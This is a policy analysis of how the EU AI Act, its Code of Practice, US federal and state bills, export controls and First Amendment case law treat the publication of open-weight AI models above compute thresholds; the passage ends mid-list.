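The guidelines do allow some control over access and use. A developer may verify who is downloading the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. A model that requires an identity check to download can therefore still count as open source, although the developer must let recipients pass it on.

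The Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties because publishing a model's weights and architecture already discloses much of what those duties would require. Models with systemic risk don't get this exemption. Publication doesn't make a model any less able to help with a cyberattack, so the European Commission's *Recital 104* page does not treat openness as a sufficient reason to excuse the developer of such a model. The copyright duties remain for every open model because weights don't show what data the developer used.

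### How the 10^25 presumption works

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. This power matters for efficient open models such as DeepSeek's R1, which appears to have been trained with well under 10^25 FLOP.

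The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate their total training compute to within 30% before the main training run. The total includes later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, including any that the developer discards. It excludes the compute used to train a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one, so distillation is an easy way to stay under the threshold. The main protection against this is the power to designate models.

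Article 52(2) lets a developer contest the presumption in its notification. The developer must show, with evidence such as benchmark scores, that its model is not among the most advanced. Suppose a research consortium trains an open model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP while the leading companies use a hundred times as much. The consortium would have a good case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and doesn't tie "high-impact" to a fixed level of capability. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the model is no longer classed as a systemic risk and may qualify for the open-source exemption.

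The Commission does not accept a promise to add safeguards as a valid argument that a model poses no systemic risk, because it treats safeguards as a way of managing that risk. This seems right for open weights in particular, since users can remove many safeguards.

The moving standard keeps the rules focused on the frontier, but a model can be behind the leaders and still be capable of serious harm, which is why Seger and colleagues avoided the term "frontier model". In principle, a developer could win its case by showing that such a model is behind the leaders. The Commission could then designate the model, but only if it noticed the danger.

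### Publishing a model above the line

Article 55 briefly states the duties of a company that plans to train a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and publish the weights. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what a company that signs the code will do. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

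The company must finalize its safety framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In the framework, it defines measurable levels of risk and explains which ones it considers acceptable. The company then assesses at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

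The tests must bring out as much of the model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could. For an open-weight model, that means fine-tuning it as an attacker would, which is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. The company can skip outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It must also leave a safety margin for later improvements to the model and for the chance that people will get around its safeguards.

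The choice between hosting and publishing matters most for reducing risks. The Code requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company will release the model. Users can remove filters and trained refusals once the weights are published, so the company has to rely more on removing dangerous material from the training data, which a user would then have to put back. If tests show a serious danger that this doesn't remove, the company may have no safeguard adequate for an open release, even if it has several that would be adequate for an API.

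Under the Code, the company must protect the weights against theft, by insiders as well as outsiders, until it publishes or deletes them. This duty doesn't amount to a ban on publishing the weights, a point the American licensing proposals of 2023 left open. The duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that people can already download, since a thief would gain little.

By the day of release, the company must normally send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The office does not have to approve the report before the release. The company compares the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when evaluators have drawn out its full abilities. For open weights, the second estimate is probably the better guide to what will happen.

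### After the weights are public

Several of the company's duties continue after release, and publication affects them unequally.

| Duty | If the company hosts the model | If it has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor how people use it | Study its own logs, within privacy limits | Search forums, code repositories and known malware, and invite reports |
| Give outside evaluators access | Provide an API or supervised hardware, including a version with fewer safeguards | Largely met by the download itself |
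| Report serious incidents | Combine its logs with outside reports | Rely mostly on outside reports |

Correcting or withdrawing a published model is harder still, because existing copies stay in use.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents start when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company that has published its weights can meet these deadlines and still report very little, because a criminal who runs the model privately has no reason to tell the company. The Code calls for companies to check police reports, news and social media, but these help only if someone has already identified the model.

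Responsibility mostly stays with the original developer. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in this example, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than removing safeguards requires. The rule spares universities and small firms that fine-tune open models, which is consistent with the aims of the July 2023 paper. But a person who publishes an uncensored version usually has no duties under this part of the Act either, so the developer has to foresee such versions before release. A developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository is still the provider, because the developer, not the website hosting the files, has placed the model on the market.

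### Does the Code favour hosted access?

The Act does not forbid this company to publish its model's weights. The closest thing to a ban is a commitment in the Code of Practice that companies will proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. If they don't, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict it, withdraw it, or keep it off the market. The same commitment applies to hosted models.

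The Code describes structured access without using the term. Measure 5.1 lists "staging the access to the model" as one of eight examples of safety measures, and gives three ways to do it: limiting an API to vetted users, widening access gradually as the company monitors use, and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A company may choose other measures if they are adequate. Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting, but the Code is much milder on this point than his 2023 paper on licensing.

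The Code requires more than assessment, since a company that finds an unacceptable danger in its model can't publish it anyway. But it doesn't go as far as presuming that access should be hosted. The company must justify the release to the AI Office, so it carries much of the burden of proof, but it writes its own standard of acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether the model meets it. How strict the system is for open weights will depend on whether the AI Office challenges weak standards.

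The Code also contains a form of the marginal-risk test. A company can avoid some requirements, including outside evaluation, if its model is about as safe as an earlier one that the Code accepts as a reference. The company must know the reference model well and account for differences in safeguards, so a developer of open weights couldn't simply point to a hosted model with similar benchmark scores.

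The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused, PPC Land reported in July 2025. Mistral's signature shows that at least one company that publishes weights thought it could accept the terms. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55 and explain how they do so, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

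### What the Commission can do now

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024 and which is one of the best-known open models above the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. These powers go much further than those of Britain's AI Security Institute, which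 can only ask companies to cooperate. They also let the Commission overrule a company's judgement that its model is safe enough to publish, although usually after the model has been published.

The timing of the Commission's review is a weakness for open models, because people can download the weights while the Commission is still reading the developer's report and testing the model. An order issued after that can do little more than stop the developer from distributing further copies and deter its next release. The Commission encourages developers to talk to it informally during training, and for open weights these talks may matter more than any later order.

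The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The open-source exemption doesn't remove the duty to publish those summaries, so even the developer of a small open model could have received a request.

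The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests for information. Arab48 reports that some were Chinese. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so some recipients were probably open-weight providers. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company broke the law.

By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies mainly sell hosted access. The same month, civil society organisations urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines, which suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those steps with any provider. It does not appear to have restricted or fined an open-weight provider, though this is hard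 to confirm because the Commission has not said whom it has questioned.

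## What happened to the bills and rules in the United States?

Congress passed no law like the EU's AI Act. Between April 2024 and September 2025, senators proposed a framework and two bills that would have given federal officials a role before a frontier model's release, but none became law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which could have made it unlawful to publish a dangerous model's weights, but the governor vetoed it. The Commerce Department put export controls on some unpublished weights, then dropped the controls before companies had to comply. California and New York passed laws requiring large developers to disclose how they manage risks, but these laws still allow developers to publish weights.

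### From a federal licence to a federal veto

In April 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a licensing regime with tiered access. It would have covered future models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), developers would need a licence before release, and the type of licence would determine how widely they could share the model. A low-risk model could be licensed for open-source deployment, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use.

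The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 did not say whether a licensee could publish a model's weights. The four senators settled that question, but they did not say how officials should judge whether a model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, which was the only thing officials would consider. Because users can remove many safeguards from a downloaded model, a strict official might license open release only for models that lacked the dangerous abilities.

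The senators sent the framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and asked for comments by 17 May. The framework listed four options for the regulator, including the Commerce and Energy departments, without choosing one. Romney hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office.

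The bill that followed in December 2024, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, dropped the licence. Its text, from the U.S. Congress, instead gives a new office in the Commerce Department the power to stop a release:

1. The office designs an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
2. The developer runs it, sends in the results and gives written notice that it wants to deploy the model. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes open-source release.
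3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If it finds that the developer hasn't reduced the risks enough, it may prohibit deployment. The developer can ask for another review or appeal.

Under the December bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill falls between advice and prohibition, because it required developers to assess their models and let officials block publication. The April framework instead required developers to get official approval before publishing.

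That difference matters a lot for open weights because the bill doesn't require a developer to wait for the review to end. It lets the Commerce Secretary issue regulations on timing, which could have required a wait. Without them, a developer might have given notice, published the weights a week later, and received the prohibition after people had copies.

The bill also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. The evaluation would measure how much a model raises risk above a baseline of what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. Suppose a foreign company publishes a covered model that helps people write malware, and an American company then wants to publish an equally capable one. Officials could still prohibit the American model because the baseline excludes the foreign one, even though anyone can already download it. Like a comparison with a fixed date, this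 test would count risk that builds up over many releases.

The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it expired when that session of the U.S. Congress ended two weeks later.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system, including by open-source release, without meeting these duties. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

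The department would test each system against realistic attempts to get around its safeguards and give the developer a report. But the bill gives the department no express power to block a system that does badly, so a developer could apparently publish the weights even after an alarming report. The bill requires an assessment, much of it done by the government, which is a much weaker requirement than the licence the same two senators proposed in 2023.

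The bill could still delay a release, because it doesn't define what taking part involves or give the department a deadline for finishing its tests. If officials counted a developer as taking part only once testing was complete, slow testing would hold up publication.

Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it had learned from testing, including recommendations on licensing requirements. Testing models before deciding on licensing answers one of the main objections to the 2023 proposals, that nobody knew enough to set the standards for a licence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of February 2026, AGORA listed the bill as proposed but not enacted.

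### What SB 1047 required

California came closer than Congress to a binding limit on release. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May, according to Fortune (2024), and both houses had approved the final version by the end of August.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covers a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

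Before training began, the developer would have to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown";
- write, follow and publish a safety protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets.

Before releasing a model, a developer would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records of its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harms include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than covered models.

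The provision that mattered most for open weights prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers did not need a licence or official approval. California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules, and if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a later violation. If the compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million, on top of any damages.

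### The amendments for open-source developers

Opponents objected mainly to the shutdown requirement and to liability for what other people did with a model. In Fortune (2024), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted that the bill would "shackle open-source development" and criticized it for holding the original developer liable when someone else misused a model. One opponent quoted in GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”* called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development".

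The early text gave them some reason to worry. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". If that meant any person, no publisher of weights could comply. An amendment replaced "a person" with the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, argued that this had always been the intention. In June, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, the senator also promised to clarify that the shutdown requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the requirement the same way in its analysis.

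The objection about altered copies was stronger. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that opponents had made several false claims in their campaign, including about the scope of the "kill switch". But it also noted that, under the 16 May version of the bill, someone could keep altering another developer's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. A company that published its model's weights might therefore have been liable for a model that others had largely remade.

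Wiener responded by moving responsibility to anyone who did enough fine-tuning. In August he set the minimum cost of that fine-tuning at $10 million and barred agencies from changing it. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the minimum, so someone who made a small change to a heavily modified model didn't inherit the duties.

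Other August amendments helped all developers. According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), they replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", removed criminal penalties for false statements, and dropped a planned new regulator. But the final bill kept a nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, to approve changes to the thresholds.

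Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

### Would SB 1047 have ended open release?

The bill would not have affected the open models of 2024, since even Llama 3.1 405B fell well below its compute threshold. A fair test is therefore a larger future model that a company wants to publish, such as one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million.

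The shutdown requirement would not stop a company from publishing a model's weights. In the final text, a full shutdown covers training, as well as models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The company would have to be able to turn off its own copies, but not copies on other people's computers. Publication itself would not count as a safety incident either. The company would have to report theft, escape or "inadvertent release" of the weights within 72 hours if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but the listed incidents do not include deliberate release.

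The prohibition on unreasonable risk is the real obstacle. The company's safety protocol must explain how its tests deal with later modifications, and the bill's definition of these includes removing safeguards. There are then three likely outcomes:

- Testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would and find that it gives no significant help with a critical harm. The company may publish the weights.
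- They find that it gives substantial help with a biological weapon. The company may be able to offer the model lawfully through an API with strong safeguards, but probably can't publish it, because those safeguards would not last.
- The results are unclear. The company has to judge whether publishing would be reasonable, and a court may disagree with it later.

The bill would therefore have ended open release only for covered models that tests showed to be seriously dangerous, so the claim that it would have ended open release in general was false. Seger and colleagues had recommended roughly the same restriction in 2023. In uncertain cases, the bill didn't require the company to prove that publication was safe, so it didn't create a presumption of hosted access. But a cautious company might have kept the weights private to avoid a lawsuit. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called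 the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models", which exaggerates its reach but describes this uncertainty fairly well.

Liability for altered copies also remained less clear than the amendments suggested. Responsibility depended on what somebody had done to the model.

| Copy of the company's model | Position in the final text |
|---|---|
| Unmodified, or combined with other software | A derivative, so the company must consider its risks |
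| Fine-tuned for $10 million or less | Missing from the list of derivatives, though the drafters probably meant to include it |
| Fine-tuned for more than $10 million, with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations | A derivative |
| Fine-tuned for more than $10 million, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | A covered model in its own right, with the fine-tuner as its developer |

The second row looks like a drafting mistake. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the definition, read literally, excluded the fine-tuning that worried supporters most. That exclusion would not necessarily have protected the company, since it still had to test for such modifications, and a court could find that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

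Enforcement would have been weakest for open models. A developer would have had up to 30 days after first releasing a model to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, including its risk assessment. At that point a court could still have ordered a hosted model offline, but not a published one.

### The governor's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

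The objection about small models suggests a broader law based on what models can do, while the objection about where models are used suggests regulating hospitals, banks and other users, as IBM had proposed in 2023. Regulating those users would do little about criminals who download a model.

Newsom's veto message doesn't mention open source or model weights, so the veto isn't evidence that he rejected limits on publishing weights. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might be warranted if it was based on evidence. He wanted a better analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

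### Export controls that exempted published weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced its AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with exports of AI chips, but it also introduced the first American export controls specifically on model weights. These controls covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had kept the weights private.

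A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to almost any other country, and officials would normally have refused one for many recipients. Exceptions would have made transfers easier for companies based in the United States and 18 allies and partners. Foreign customers could still have used a model through an API.

The rule exempted published weights. An American company might therefore need a licence to copy its private model to a foreign firm's data centre, but not to post the same weights on a public website, where people in China could download them. American export law had long excluded most published technology, and the department chose not to make an exception for AI. It reasoned that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks at the time.

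The department also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since foreign buyers could download the open model instead. The controls would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a stronger open one. This makes sense as export policy, but it is almost the opposite of a presumption of hosted access, because the rule was meant to keep private weights from reaching rivals and left developers to decide whether to publish.

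Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with countries that faced tighter limits on chips. Model weights lost their export controls along with the chip restrictions, although the department's reasons had little to do with weights.

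### The state laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener turned the group's recommendations into SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

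SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new model. The bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for developers' safety plans, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the state doesn't decide whether those plans are adequate.

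New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Their version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also passed a bill on frontier AI, SB 315.

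The table compares the California and New York laws with SB 1047 and with what a mandate for structured access would need.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Structured-access mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish a redacted safety protocol | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar to SB 53 | Disclose who gets which kind of access, and why |
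| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Report incidents, and restrict or withdraw access where necessary |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required | Check that access controls work |
| Publishing weights | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Developer decides | Developer decides | Forbidden unless the developer shows that it is safe enough |

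A developer of open weights can comply with SB 53 without changing how it releases models. It publishes its framework, posts its report along with the weights, and tells the state about serious incidents it discovers. The law requires developers to explain how they protect weights from theft, but only "unreleased" weights. As with the EU's reporting duty, an open-weight developer will probably learn of fewer incidents than a company that hosts its model.

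Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked whether a developer met its legal duties, including the limit on unreasonable risk. Without such a limit, an audit requirement would not necessarily prevent the release of a dangerous model, because a company can follow its own procedures fully and still publish one.

SB 53 gives some legal force to a company's promises, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework says the company will keep a model's weights private once tests show a certain dangerous capability, publishing them anyway could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains any material change within 30 days. A competitor that never made the promise doesn't have to keep its weights private.

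## Could a government have enforced a ban on publishing weights?

No American law bans developers from publishing model weights, so no court appears to have ruled on whether such a ban would be constitutional. In practice, a government could probably have stopped its own leading developers from publishing new models, because those developers are few and easy to find, but it would have had much less power over copies already in circulation and over developers abroad.

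### What the encryption cases decided

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Posting such software on a public website counted as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, and this one gave officials almost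 unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline once an application went to the president, and did not let applicants ask a court to review a refusal.

The ruling was narrow. The judges thought much software is not expressive, and they took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The ruling also has no legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, according to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein's remaining claim failed in 2003 because he lacked standing, the right to bring the suit.

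Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code, but told him that an electronic version might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. What the code can do matters only when a court decides whether the restriction is justified. The government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it directly. The court accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but sent the case back without deciding whether it did here.

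A court can accept that code is speech and still bar its publication. In 2001 a third appeals court held that the First Amendment applied to a program for decoding DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it.

### Are weights speech or a machine part?

The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does, and that people who publish them have a protected interest in doing so. On its own, this argument is too broad, because it would also cover the signal a garage-door remote sends to a machine.

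A better version of the argument is that developers publish weights partly so that other scientists can examine and improve them. CDT gave NTIA the example of researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. A licence requirement would burden this exchange much as the encryption rules burdened Bernstein's. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, adds that it should matter a lot that the technology is a large *language* model.

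The fullest reply is Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Even a skilled engineer can't read billions of numbers and understand what they mean. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. The First Amendment would cover everything if an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it.

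Rozenshtein allows that a ban might violate users' rights if it kept them from using AI models at all, as banning a video game would. But most people use hosted models, so they don't need the weights. Somebody who published weights as a protest against regulation might also challenge a ban. The government could still win that case if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and if the restriction went no further than necessary.

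His argument seems right about the typical download, since most people presumably want to run the model. It is weaker for interpretability researchers, who study the weights themselves, though they also need computers to do so. A ban would probably be easier to defend if it let these researchers obtain the weights.

The most recent appeals ruling on code, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), makes the purpose of publication more important. The case concerned computer files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use falls outside the First Amendment. The publisher lost because its complaint contained too few facts for the court to judge whether its files were expressive. A developer of open weights would face the same test in that court, but could at least point to published research that depends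 on weights.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further proof that the code is expressive, and argues that appeals courts now disagree on this. New Jersey filed a brief opposing the request on 25 November 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the request was still pending in early December.

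Even a ruling on gun files might not settle the matter for AI. At least three questions remain open:

- Are model weights protected speech at all?
- If they are, is the evidence of danger strong enough to justify a ban?
- Is hosted access an adequate substitute for people who want the weights?

Courts can answer these questions only if a government restricts publication and someone with standing sues. Ball has asked who outside the AI companies could bring such a suit.

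Until then, legislators can at least avoid the faults that the judges found in the encryption rules. A licence with clear criteria, a firm deadline and a right of appeal would be more likely to survive in court than one that leaves everything to officials. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline had no criteria for approving publication, while the senators' bill of December 2024 gave officials 90 days for a review and let developers appeal. If courts applied the test from Junger's case, the government would have to show real harm, which would be difficult because studies of marginal risk are inconclusive. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how two constraints besides the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, could make model licensing vulnerable.

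### The exemption for published information

American export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, including software posted on a public website. The AI Diffusion Rule kept this exemption, so it controlled only unpublished weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares the result to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online.

The government could narrow the exemption, as it once did for encryption. In Junger's time, posting encryption software online required a licence unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out. Officials could try a similar rule for weights above a threshold, but it would invite the same lawsuits. The encryption rule also didn't last, and by 2002 the government required only an email notice by the time the source code became public, according to its brief in Bernstein's case, *Defs.' Opposition to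 Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

Export controls are a poor tool against open release even without the exemption. They restrict transfers to foreigners, so an American criminal could still download the model. A developer might offer the weights only to Americans, but a single recipient could pass them on to everyone else. To keep the weights from foreign adversaries, the government would in effect have to ban publication at home too.

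### Orders to developers, platforms, cloud providers and users

A government could direct a ban at four kinds of party, and its orders would achieve much more before publication than after it.

| Party | Order before publication | Order after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keeps the weights private, provided nobody steals them | Ends the official download, but leaves existing copies in use |
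| Hosting platform | Closes the most convenient route to the public | Makes copies harder to find, while file-sharing continues |
| Cloud provider | Can reveal or stop large training runs on rented hardware | Stops some people from running the largest models |
| User | Deters employees and thieves from leaking the weights | Deters companies and universities more than criminals |

The most effective measure is an order to the developer before publication. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they have staff, offices and money that a court can reach. Even a hostile publisher may respond to legal pressure. New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed in July 2018, and the company took its gun files off its website within days. It then mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards until November, when the state made it a crime to give them to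 unlicensed residents. The company returned to online distribution in 2020, but now screens out those residents and anyone outside the United States, as Krause recounts. The legal pressure could not retrieve files that visitors had already downloaded.

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can deter casual users by removing a model. It could recognise exact copies by their digital fingerprints, though altered versions would be harder to find. A determined developer can still release weights over BitTorrent, as Mistral did.

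How much a cloud provider can prevent depends on the size of the model. At two bytes for each parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fill

405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes.

A common data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the user needs at least 11 just to load the model. Most people would have to rent that hardware, and a provider could refuse. But compressing each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, reduces the total to about 203 gigabytes, which fits on three chips. A criminal group could buy those or rent them in another country.

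Cloud providers also can't easily tell what their customers are running without inspecting private data. Companies that sell ready-made access to open models are easier to regulate, because they choose which models to offer. A government could require them to check customers' identities and keep logs. This would restore some of the controls of hosted access, but only for people who choose to use those companies.

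Orders to users are the weakest way to enforce a ban. The short prison terms in the Center for AI Policy's bill might deter a university, but someone planning a biological attack already risks a far longer sentence. Private use also leaves little evidence for the police to find.

### When one country bans and another publishes

Suppose country A bans publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In January its leading developer finishes such a model and offers it through an API. In July a developer in country B publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

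Suppose country A stops a developer from publishing a model's weights in January, and a developer in country B publishes the weights of an equally capable model in July. Until July, A's rule keeps the capability off private machines everywhere. After that it prevents very little, because a criminal in A can download B's model. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* makes the same point about American restrictions.

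The rule can still do some good after July. If A's developers remain ahead, it also delays the open release of their next model. It may slow B's developers too, since they can no longer build on weights from A, though they may still train their models on answers from the APIs of A's developers. A can order platforms and cloud companies on its territory to remove B's model. It can also fine B's developer if the developer does business in A, much as the EU can fine foreign companies under the AI Act. A developer with no money or customers in A could ignore the fine.

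The rule would disadvantage A for as long as it lasted. A's universities and small companies would have to build on B's models or rent access to models at home. Some developers might move abroad, and NTIA warned that restrictions could leave the United States and its allies with less control over how particular weights spread. A could reduce the harm by letting its developers publish anything no more capable than what is already public, but the limit would then depend on what the least cautious developer anywhere had released.

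An agreement between the two countries would therefore need to cover more than a shared threshold:

- which capabilities the countries test for, and how they lower the compute threshold as training gets cheaper;
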